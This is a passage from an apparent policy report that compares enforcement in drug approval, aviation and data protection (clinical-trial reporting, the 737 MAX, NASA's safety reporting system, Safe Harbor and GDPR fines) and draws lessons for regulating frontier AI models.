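The FDA has done much worse with a disclosure rule. Under a 2007 law, whoever runs certain clinical trials must post the results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Without this requirement, companies can publish the trials that went well and withhold the rest, which misleads doctors about how well a drug works. Officials did not put into effect a detailed rule settling which trials the law covered until 2017.

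In a study published in The Lancet in 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial that they could identify as due under the new rule by September 2019:

| Result | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |
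| Total due | 4,209 | 100% |

Poor detection can't explain this result, because the three researchers wrote software that identified each overdue trial in the registry, and they published the list online. The duty is also precise, unlike New York City's rule on hiring software. A sponsor (the organisation responsible for a trial) is in breach even if the trial looks overdue only because the sponsor entered the wrong date.

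The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day ($12,103 after adjusting for inflation), or about $4.4 million a year for each trial, but DeVito and his co-authors found no fine and no public record of any other enforcement action under the new rule. They estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019. An FDA analyst had told them in 2018 that the agency's goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance".

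The FDA has since become more active but apparently still hasn't fined anyone. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties listed eight formal notices of noncompliance, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. The agency sends a preliminary notice before a formal one. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013. The agency has sent about 3% as many formal notices. That would be a good sign if most recipients posted their results after the preliminary notice, but the counts don't show whether they did.

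In March 2026 the FDA also sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency's analysis found that 29.6% of trials whose results were very likely due still hadn't reported them, compared with the 36.2% that DeVito and his co-authors found in 2019. The two analyses selected trials slightly differently, so the actual improvement may be larger or smaller. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. The FDA had already sent Duchesnay a preliminary notice about a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

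Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who advise on FDA matters, think results more often go unreported because of a missed deadline, staff turnover or a sponsor that no longer exists. The 2020 study gives their view some support. The odds of reporting were about 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, and trials sponsored by the US government had the worst on-time rate, at 31.4%. But a sponsor with an embarrassing result has less reason to fix its paperwork, so both explanations can be true of the same trial.

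This also makes the FDA's restraint easier to understand. Two of the eight formal notices went to individual doctors, and a fine of $4.4 million a year would be far out of proportion for a researcher who forgot to upload a table. That is a reason to start with a small fine, but it doesn't justify going years without fining anyone.

### What disclosure rules achieve without fines

A disclosure rule without fines can still have some effect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that 46% of 1,091 trials had posted results on the registry, and compared this with 77% in earlier research on trials under a legal mandate. The mandate covers later-stage trials of regulated products, so the two groups differed in other ways and the law probably accounts for only part of the gap.

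Reporting was much better for trials that companies used to win approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) looked at approved drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Only 10 of the 101 trials outside the 2007 law had posted results, compared with all 41 of the trials under it. Publication of trials without a positive result also improved. Before the law, 10 of 29 such trials went unpublished and another seven were published with a misleading interpretation. After it, none of six went unpublished and one was published with a misleading interpretation.

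The sample has only forty-one trials, all of which supported drugs that succeeded. But the FDA wasn't fining companies in this group either. The most likely difference is that these companies needed the FDA's approval. Applicants have to certify to the FDA that they have met the registry's requirements, and few companies would risk an approval worth hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid posting a table of results.

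### When the drug is already on sale

The FDA also loses much of its leverage once it approves a drug. Since 1992 it has been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases early, based on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might win this accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial while it sells the drug.

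The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed this arrangement in 2022. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs whose trials were overdue.

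Drug companies completed the studies they owed after approval for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the great majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials*. The inspector general's figures are consistent with this, since the 35 overdue applications were 13% of all accelerated approvals. But the FDA has been slow to deal with companies that don't finish.

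Makena is the best-known case. The FDA approved it in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth, but the confirmatory trial did not show a benefit. The Hospitalist reports that the agency proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and the hearing took place in October 2022. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, with immediate effect. This was two and a half years after it first proposed doing so (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Because Makena was already approved, it stayed on sale during the delay, whereas a delay before approval would have kept it off the market.

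Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. Companies must report their progress every six months, RAPS adds, and the agency has stronger powers to withdraw a drug if its maker doesn't pursue the trial diligently.

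Starting confirmatory trials early seems to help. Cancer drugs moved from accelerated to full approval nearly two years sooner if the trial was already under way, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Confirmatory Trials Should Start Before Accelerated Approval*. Funding may explain some of that gap, because a company with enough money to start early can also finish quickly. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 requirements for confirmatory trials that were overdue by January 2026, seven of them by more than a year. The inspector general counted drug applications instead of requirements, so the two counts aren't directly comparable and it's too early to conclude that the reform worked.

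Required follow-up studies can also lag for drugs with ordinary approval. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its own experts, and required a further safety study. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the manufacturer, Amgen, had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients by autumn 2025. At that pace, enrolment would take more than 50 years. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was meant to measure, and the FDA identified dozens of cases with a possible or probable link to the drug. It asked Amgen to withdraw the drug, but Amgen declined, according to Citeline's *Post-Marketing Regulation & Studies*. In April 2026 the agency began the formal process of withdrawing approval.

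Broader powers haven't clearly made the FDA act faster on drug safety. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency order studies and safety label changes after a drug went on sale. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that a review of 560 drugs found no significant overall difference between the periods before and after the law in how long the agency took to first act on safety, though some kinds of action came earlier.

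### What approval costs

Approval before sale is expensive, and it harms some patients by delaying drugs they need. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, six months of unnecessary delay results in about 500 deaths. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and their families can complain, while people who die waiting for a good one usually never learn that it would have helped.

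Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) argues that the FDA is "far too rigid" and objects that it has turned drugs away because their makers relied on historical data, studied patients in only one region, or had minor manufacturing problems. The alliance is an advocacy group and bases much of this on five case studies, which can't show how common such refusals are. Its complaint about single-region studies is also debatable, since a drug can work differently in another population. But the government evidently shares some of the concern, because in June 2026 the health department proposed several measures to speed up drug development.

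Long reviews would be harder to bear in AI, where products change faster. The FDA generally aims to decide on a new kind of drug within ten months of accepting the application. If OpenAI had needed a ten-month review for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in early February 2026, the model would have come out in early December, after GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 had replaced it. People worried about the pace of AI might see this delay as a benefit, but it would also hold back ordinary improvements, including better safeguards, unless the rules let those through quickly.

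### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from drug approval is to require evidence before release, while the company still needs something from the regulator. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model with gaps in its safety file and argue about them later, as in the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers. A rule narrower than drug approval would bar release until the file was complete, without asking an official to judge whether the model was safe. An incomplete file would then delay the release, which would hurt the company more than the regulator.

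The trial registry is also worth copying. It shows what each sponsor must report and when, so three researchers were able to measure compliance across a whole country without special access. Nothing comparable exists for frontier models, so outsiders have to gather system cards and safety frameworks from each company's website. A registry would be cheap, but judging by the trial figures, it probably wouldn't be enough without someone willing to impose fines.

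Thalidomide reached Americans through trials, which also shows the danger of regulating only sales. Likewise, requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack unless the rules had also covered testing.

Much of the rest is harder to transfer to AI. Drug regulators usually know what a trial should measure, such as whether patients survive longer, and can compare people who took the drug with people who didn't. No one can run that kind of trial on a catastrophe that has never happened, so AI developers rely on substitute measures, such as whether a model can answer difficult questions about pathogens. A later trial showed that the substitute measure used for Makena was misleading, but an AI test may have no later trial to correct it. Any proposal to require approval for AI models would still need a standard for what counts as enough evidence.

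A drug is also a fixed product. The tablet a patient takes should be the same as the ones in the trial, and a company needs permission to change it significantly. A developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to tools that weren't part of the tests. Regulators would have to decide which changes need a new review. If the threshold is too low, companies will spend their time filing paperwork for trivial updates, and if it's too high, the model in use may soon be very different from the one approved.

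AI models are also harder to withdraw than drugs. When the FDA withdrew Makena, selling it became illegal that day. A company can shut off a model on its own servers just as quickly, but once it has published the weights, people who downloaded them can keep using the model whatever a regulator decides.

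## Comparing with aviation

Airliners, like new drugs, need official approval before they enter service. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it, but the agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking and relies on pilots and mechanics to report their own mistakes. The reporting system is one of the best examples of effective light-touch enforcement. Relying on manufacturers' employees went badly wrong with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

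### Three certificates and the power to ground

The duties of a manufacturer are unusually clear, because it needs three separate approvals:

- A type certificate confirms that a design meets detailed safety standards.
- A production certificate allows a factory to build copies of that design.
- An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane matches the design and is safe to fly.

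The FAA also keeps more leverage after approval than the drug regulator does. It can order airlines to inspect, repair or ground all aircraft of a given type without going to court first.

The FAA was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the type the next day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency followed on 12 March, and the FAA did so on 13 March.

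The European agency normally accepts much of the FAA's work on American planes, but this time it reviewed the MAX itself and kept it grounded about two months longer than the FAA did. FAA approval alone wasn't enough for Boeing to return the plane to the European market. The European Commission could provide a similar check on American AI models if it had enough staff to evaluate them.

### Separating the investigator from the regulator

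The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and is independent of the FAA. It can demand records and question witnesses, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. The separation is useful because the FAA's own mistakes may have contributed to an accident, and an agency is poorly placed to investigate itself. Plaintiffs can't use the board's conclusions about cause as evidence in damages suits, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

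The NTSB's weakness is that it can only recommend changes. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data on thousands of close passes between helicopters and airliners in the area. Nobody with the power to act on that evidence did so in time. In 2026 the NTSB called the FAA's response to its recommendations inadequate, according to the German trade site airliners.de (*NTSB stuft FAA-Reaktion auf Sicherheitsempfehlungen nach Reagan-Kollision als unzureichend ein*). That November a National Academies review found that hazardous gaps that had contributed to the collision persisted (Daleo 2026, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*).

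### Reports in exchange for limited punishment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop because the crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned only its own pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how these events led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in April 1976.

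The FAA pays for the system, but NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, runs it. The FAA recognised that people would not trust a reporting system run by the body that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report of a mistake or hazard.
2. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as a dated receipt, and keeps no copy.
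3. Analysts remove other identifying details, alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard, and add selected reports to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from another source, it can still find a violation. But it imposes no fine or licence suspension if the reporter has the receipt and meets the other conditions.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out those conditions. The violation must have been accidental and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must have had no violation on record in the previous five years and filed within ten days of the mistake or of when they should have noticed it. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

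Many airlines also run their own programmes under an agreement with the FAA, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes. These offer stronger protection but involve the regulator more directly:

| | NASA's system | Airline programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a report | NASA analysts | A committee of the company, the employees' group and an FAA inspector |
| What the reporter gains | No fine or suspension, though the FAA may record a violation | No FAA action at all if the committee accepts the report |
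| What the programme excludes | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, lack of competence | Crimes, drug or alcohol cases, falsification, reckless or deliberate violations |
| How problems get fixed | NASA alerts others but can't order a correction | The committee can require retraining, and an employee who doesn't complete it loses protection |

The airline programmes are weaker when the company itself is the problem. The committee can recommend a change to the airline's procedures, but the airline may decline as long as the programme records why.

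NASA's system received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA now puts the usual figure above 10,000 a month, although only 8,846 arrived in February 2026. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports in total and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Easier online filing or greater trust could explain the growth, so it doesn't show that flying has become more dangerous. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknowable.

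People report because they trust NASA and because they get a receipt that can limit their punishment. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The receipt is valuable because a pilot can lose a licence over a mistake, and air traffic controllers or radar records may reveal it even if the pilot doesn't report it. Without a realistic chance of punishment, the receipt would give people little reason to report, so this kind of light-touch enforcement depends on ordinary enforcement.

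Voluntary safety reporting in aviation also depends on some secrecy. In October 2026 the FAA extended protection from public-records requests to safety information that companies share through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that the order does not protect information about possible crimes, falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and that it lets the FAA publish data with identifying details removed. Companies will probably share more as a result, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the FAA acted on what it learned.

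### From fines to correction

In 2015 the FAA told its inspectors to correct more violations through counselling, training or better procedures. They were to save penalties mainly for conduct that was deliberate, reckless or especially dangerous, and for people who failed to fix a problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020):

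| FAA office | Enforcement actions in 2012 | In 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification, which oversees manufacturers | 280 | 28 | −90% |
| Flight Standards, which oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics | 4,998 | 881 | −82% |
| All seven offices with figures | 9,079 | 2,661 | −71% |

These figures make the FAA look more lenient than it was. They include warning letters and similar administrative steps, which account for most of the fall. Legal actions such as fines and licence suspensions fell only slightly. The median fine stayed at roughly $5,000 to $6,000, and the median suspension rose from 60 days to 90.

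Officials in six of the seven field offices that GAO interviewed said it had become easier to get cooperation. But the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy improved safety, and three of its eight safety offices had no plans to do so. The agency accepted GAO's advice and began annual reviews. According to GAO, some offices still reported in June 2025, ten years after the policy began, that they couldn't measure how well it kept companies in compliance. So it is unclear whether enforcement changed conduct even in aviation, which has one of the most admired safety regimes.

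Audits of individual airlines give more reason for concern. For nearly two years, the FAA let Southwest fly many aircraft that broke weight-and-balance rules because it accepted the airline's argument that the issues were "low safety risks", according to AVweb's *DOT: The FAA Failed On Southwest Oversight*. People acting for the FAA had also approved 88 used aircraft, bought abroad by Southwest, without inspecting them sufficiently. In an earlier Southwest case, from 2008, investigators found that relationships between airlines and FAA inspectors had undermined their joint safety programmes, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

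The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, found that the agency had left one set of maintenance problems at SkyWest, a regional airline, unresolved for more than four years. It also found that FAA inspectors there did not always recognise repeat violations. That is a serious flaw in a policy of correction first, because repeat violations are one of the main signs that correction has failed, and inspectors who miss them may keep treating them as first offences. However, auditors don't choose airlines at random, so these cases can't show how common the problem is.

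### When company staff act for the regulator

The FAA authorises some companies to test aircraft and issue approvals on its behalf. At Boeing, the company's own employees do this work. The FAA has practical reasons to delegate, since its aircraft certification office reported only 818 inspection staff in 2019 and a manufacturer's engineers know its designs best. Europe's aviation agency also relies on manufacturers. It approves a company's design organisation, which then declares that its work meets the rules, and the agency decides how much to check. AI regulators with small staffs will also be tempted to rely on the companies they regulate.

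The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's input, and allowed a single sensor to trigger it. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't recover.

The Justice Department alleged that Boeing had not adequately explained MCAS to the FAA group that evaluated pilot training. JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing* (2021) adds that Boeing left the information out of manuals and training materials, and allegedly continued to conceal changes to the software after airlines began flying the plane. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the software, because airlines prefer a new model that doesn't require their pilots to train in a simulator.

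Delegation and concealment made each other worse, because the more checking the FAA left to Boeing, the more it depended on Boeing to disclose problems voluntarily. A House committee that investigated the crashes found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. Reporting those concerns risked delaying their employer's most important product.

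Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without the pilot's input. It also gives the FAA a say over which manufacturers' employees may act on the agency's behalf, forbids managers to interfere with those employees' work, and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

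New requirements after the crashes significantly delayed approval of the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, which the FAA certified only in August 2026 (Digital Journal, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*, 2026). The FAA certified the larger MAX 10 in October, and that approval triggered further safety requirements across the MAX fleet (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

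### What the $2.5 billion paid for

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA group, as announced in the Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021). Most of the money was not a punishment. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* gives the parts:

| Part | Amount | Share of total |
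|---|---|---|
| Compensation for airlines that had bought the MAX | $1.77 billion | 70% |
| Fund for the victims' families | $500 million | 20% |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 10% |

Boeing recorded a $743.6 million charge for the settlement, according to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*. The charge covered only the penalty and the families' fund because Boeing had already set money aside for the airlines. The 20-month grounding cost the company far more than the penalty did.

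Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge against Boeing after three years if the company met their conditions, and they did not require a guilty plea. They decided against an independent monitor because they attributed the concealment to specific individuals and did not consider it pervasive, according to PubKGroup. A jury later acquitted the only person they charged, a former Boeing pilot.

### The door plug and its consequences

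On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year period ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and cited ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

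The FAA grounded similar planes for inspection and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. In September 2025 it proposed a fine of about $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the accident. The alleged violations included the kind of pressure the 2020 law was meant to stop. The FAA said a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the agency to approve a plane that the colleague had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

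The cap was potentially a much stronger sanction than the fine. Holding back just one $50 million plane a month would delay $600 million of revenue in a year, nearly 200 times the proposed fine. The actual cost was probably lower, because Boeing's own production problems kept it below the cap for much of the period. But the cap also gave Boeing a reason to fix its factory, since the FAA would not raise the cap until satisfied with the company's progress.

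The criminal case achieved less. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The government then negotiated a new agreement without a guilty plea and asked the judge to dismiss the case. The judge did so in November 2025, but doubted that the dismissal served the public interest.

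The FAA has since returned some of Boeing's authority. After the MAX crashes, the agency stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes, and it later did the same for the 787. It returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025 and the rest in July 2026, after an eight-month safety review described in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). But the agency still controls Boeing's expansion, and in November 2026 the company had yet to complete an FAA audit that it must pass before delivering planes from a new 737 line or speeding up production, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

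### Applying aviation's methods to AI

AI developers already have near misses in testing, comparable to the one before the TWA crash, and an early warning from one company might have helped the others. California requires reports only of the most serious incidents, so a confidential channel for lesser ones would fill a gap. It should protect an engineer who reports an honest mistake, but not a company that deliberately neglects safety. Larkfield, for example, would not be protected for knowingly launching with its pathogen test half done.

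Such a channel would be harder to run for AI. Thousands of pilots may fly the same route, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which company a report came from. An AI engineer also has no licence to lose and may doubt that a regulator would ever discover a mistake. Regulators would have to get better at finding incidents themselves before limited immunity gave engineers much reason to report.

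Independent investigation would be easier to apply to AI. OpenAI was able to limit what outsiders reviewed after the Hugging Face hack, but an AI equivalent of the NTSB could choose its own questions and demand the logs. It would still need the company's expertise, and could follow the NTSB, which lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts of an accident but keeps them out of its analysis.

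The MAX shows the risk of relying on checkers who depend on the company they check. The external auditors in the White House accord can have other clients, which makes them more independent than a Boeing employee, but developers still hire them. The accord also lacks three protections found in the 2020 aviation law: government approval of each appointment, a ban on pressuring the checkers and direct contact with the regulator.

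Aviation regulators can also draw on a long record of failures that engineers understand. A worn part or a misheard instruction tends to cause trouble in familiar ways, so fixing small problems can prevent large ones. AI has small incidents too, but nobody knows whether preventing them would prevent a catastrophe, and a new model may fail in ways that earlier ones didn't.

Airlines have stronger reasons to cooperate on safety than AI developers do. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and pilots share the danger with their passengers. A disaster at one AI company could also hurt its rivals by bringing stricter rules, but much of the harm might fall on people who never used the product. Even in aviation, a shared interest in safety doesn't always produce cooperation. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid a crash, but it still withheld details of MCAS from the people deciding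 how to train pilots.

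## Comparing with data protection

Privacy regulators rarely check a product in advance, as aviation regulators do with planes, so they rely on companies' declarations and on penalties after the fact. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from the EU through self-certification, which meant declaring that they met a standard without anyone checking first. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Penalties have grown much larger, but regulators impose them late, and companies have paid very little of the largest ones.

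### Safe Harbor

EU law generally barred companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection, and the US had no general privacy law. The Safe Harbor agreement let American companies qualify one at a time:

1. The company adopted seven privacy principles and published a policy saying that it followed them.
2. It named a body to handle complaints, and either checked its own compliance or hired someone to do so.
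3. It certified all this to the US Commerce Department, and repeated the certification every year.
4. The department put the company on a public list, and European businesses could then send it data.

The US government's *Safe Harbor Overview* described the program as a "simpler and cheaper" way to comply, especially for small firms. If a member broke its commitments, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat that as deception.

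Galexia, an Australian consultancy, downloaded the Safe Harbor list in October 2008. *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) reports that the list held 1,597 records. The US Department of Commerce had marked 342 of the organisations as no longer current and another 136 had failed to renew, so about 30% of the records were out of date. That figure does not measure how the remaining members treated people's data. Galexia judged that only 348 companies met even the most basic requirements.

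Other companies claimed to be members when they weren't. Galexia found 208 false claims in 2008, 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013, according to evidence published by the European Parliament (2013). Membership also grew in those years, so the rate of false claims may not have doubled, but there is little sign of deterrence.

The FTC brought no Safe Harbor cases until 2009, when it acted against six organisations for falsely claiming membership. It had brought 39 by the time the scheme ended. Of these, 36 were about false membership claims, which an official can prove by comparing an organisation's website with the membership list. Only three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, alleged that a company had broken the scheme's privacy principles.

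Officials had early warning of the problem. A 2004 study found "numerous" deficiencies, and the EU passed the results to the Commerce Department, but neither side appears to have changed anything, according to World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities*. The group also found no evidence that the department had audited or seriously reviewed the scheme in its first decade. Widespread false claims by companies were not enough to end Safe Harbor. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015, after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems challenged Facebook's data transfers, but the ruling was mainly about American surveillance.

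### Facebook's two orders

The FTC's case against Facebook led to much heavier enforcement years later. In 2011 the agency alleged that Facebook had made public some information it had told users they could keep private. The resulting order, final in August 2012, carried no fine. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

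Facebook still let some apps collect data about a user's friends. About 270,000 people installed one personality quiz, and through them its developer obtained data on up to 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015. The scandal broke in March 2018, when a former Cambridge Analytica employee spoke to journalists.

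The required assessments did not prevent it. PwC, which Facebook paid to do them, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated effectively in the two years to February 2017, a period that includes the newspaper report.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order. This was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty at the time. The FTC could seek such a sum only because the order already existed. Facebook's share price rose when news of the settlement leaked, suggesting that investors had feared worse. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, arguing that it didn't change the company's business model or hold its executives accountable.

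The settlement also required an independent privacy committee of the board, stronger outside assessments and regular certifications from Mark Zuckerberg. These requirements resemble the committee and auditor in the White House accord that Zuckerberg helped draft in 2026, except that breaking the 2019 settlement can lead to another penalty. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then Meta, had broken its new obligations too, but Meta disputed this.

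### What the GDPR requires and how breaches surface

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. It must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data secure, delete it when no longer needed, and give people a copy on request. Some of these duties are precise. For example, a company normally has one month to answer a request for a copy, and it is easy to check whether it met that deadline, whereas people might disagree about whether its use of data was "fair".

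Regulators learn of breaches from complaints, their own inquiries and the companies themselves. A company that loses control of personal data must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Regulators received an average of 443 such notifications a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% on the year before, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026).

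DLA Piper describes European regulators as inundated with breach notifications, and the European Commission has proposed limiting notifications to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. California has the opposite problem, because OpenAI's models could break into another company without triggering a mandatory report. Regulators can raise the reporting threshold if they receive too many reports, but they have little basis for setting it if they receive none.

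### Large fines and small receipts

Regulators in the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had imposed €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026, by DLA Piper's count. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower total of €6.11 billion from 2,685 fines up to March. Most of the difference is a €746 million fine against Amazon, which a Luxembourg court set aside that month. Neither count includes fines that regulators kept confidential or two large fines, against Google and Uber, announced that autumn.

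The largest cases include these:

| Company | Fine | Main issue | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2023) | €1.2 billion | Sending Europeans' data to the US | On appeal |
| Uber (2026) | €825 million | Automated decisions to suspend drivers | On appeal |
| Amazon (2021) | €746 million | Use of customers' data for advertising | Set aside and returned to the regulator |
| TikTok (2025) | €530 million | Sending Europeans' data to China | On appeal |
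| Google (2026) | €403 million | Use and storage of location data | Not payable until a court confirms it |

Ireland accounts for more than half of the €7.1 billion because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page, updated in April 2026, lists every fine that the Irish regulator has imposed:

| Status | Number of fines | Amount |
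|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
| On appeal | 12 | €4,018.1 million |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.1 million |

The regulator has therefore collected 60% of its fines but only 0.5% of the money. Most of what it has received came from a single €17 million fine against Meta. Universities, councils and a credit union that owed €5,000 have paid, while 11 of the 12 fines on appeal are against large technology companies. In September, after the Google fine, the regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in total but had still collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

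Under Irish law, these companies do not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Appeals can also succeed, so they are not necessarily delaying tactics. One Luxembourg ruling upheld Amazon's fine in March 2025, but another overturned it a year later. Still, Meta had not had to pay its 2023 fine three years on, a long time for a penalty meant to change a company's behaviour.

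### How many cases end in a fine

An average of 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities ended in a fine from 2018 to 2023, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*. The figure from noyb, a campaign group that Schrems founded, covers both complaints and inquiries that regulators opened themselves. The share is lower in Ireland. The Irish regulator concluded 11,734 cases in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the regulator's own list shows four fines that year, or about one for every 2,900 cases. TikTok's fine accounted for nearly all of the total amount fined.

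A low rate doesn't prove that regulators are lenient. Some complaints are unfounded, and if a shop finally sends a customer her data after the regulator contacts it, a fine may add little. The figure would be stronger evidence of leniency if it covered only confirmed breaches. But Ireland's regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 4,426 more than it concluded, so people who complain now may wait longer.

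Data protection enforcement is already slow. European consumer groups complained about Google's location tracking in November 2018, and the Irish regulator opened its inquiry in February 2020 (BEUC, *Google in cross hairs of Irish data protection authority for location tracking*, 2020). The regulator fined Google in September 2026, nearly eight years after the complaints. The inquiry covered conduct only up to February 2020.

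Google's case is unusually slow, but ordinary cases are slow too. noyb's closed cases involving the Austrian regulator took an average of two years and one month, according to noyb's *DSB (Austria)*. noyb's pending cases there had already been open for an average of two years and nine months, so the figure for closed cases understates the usual wait.

### Why cross-border cases stall

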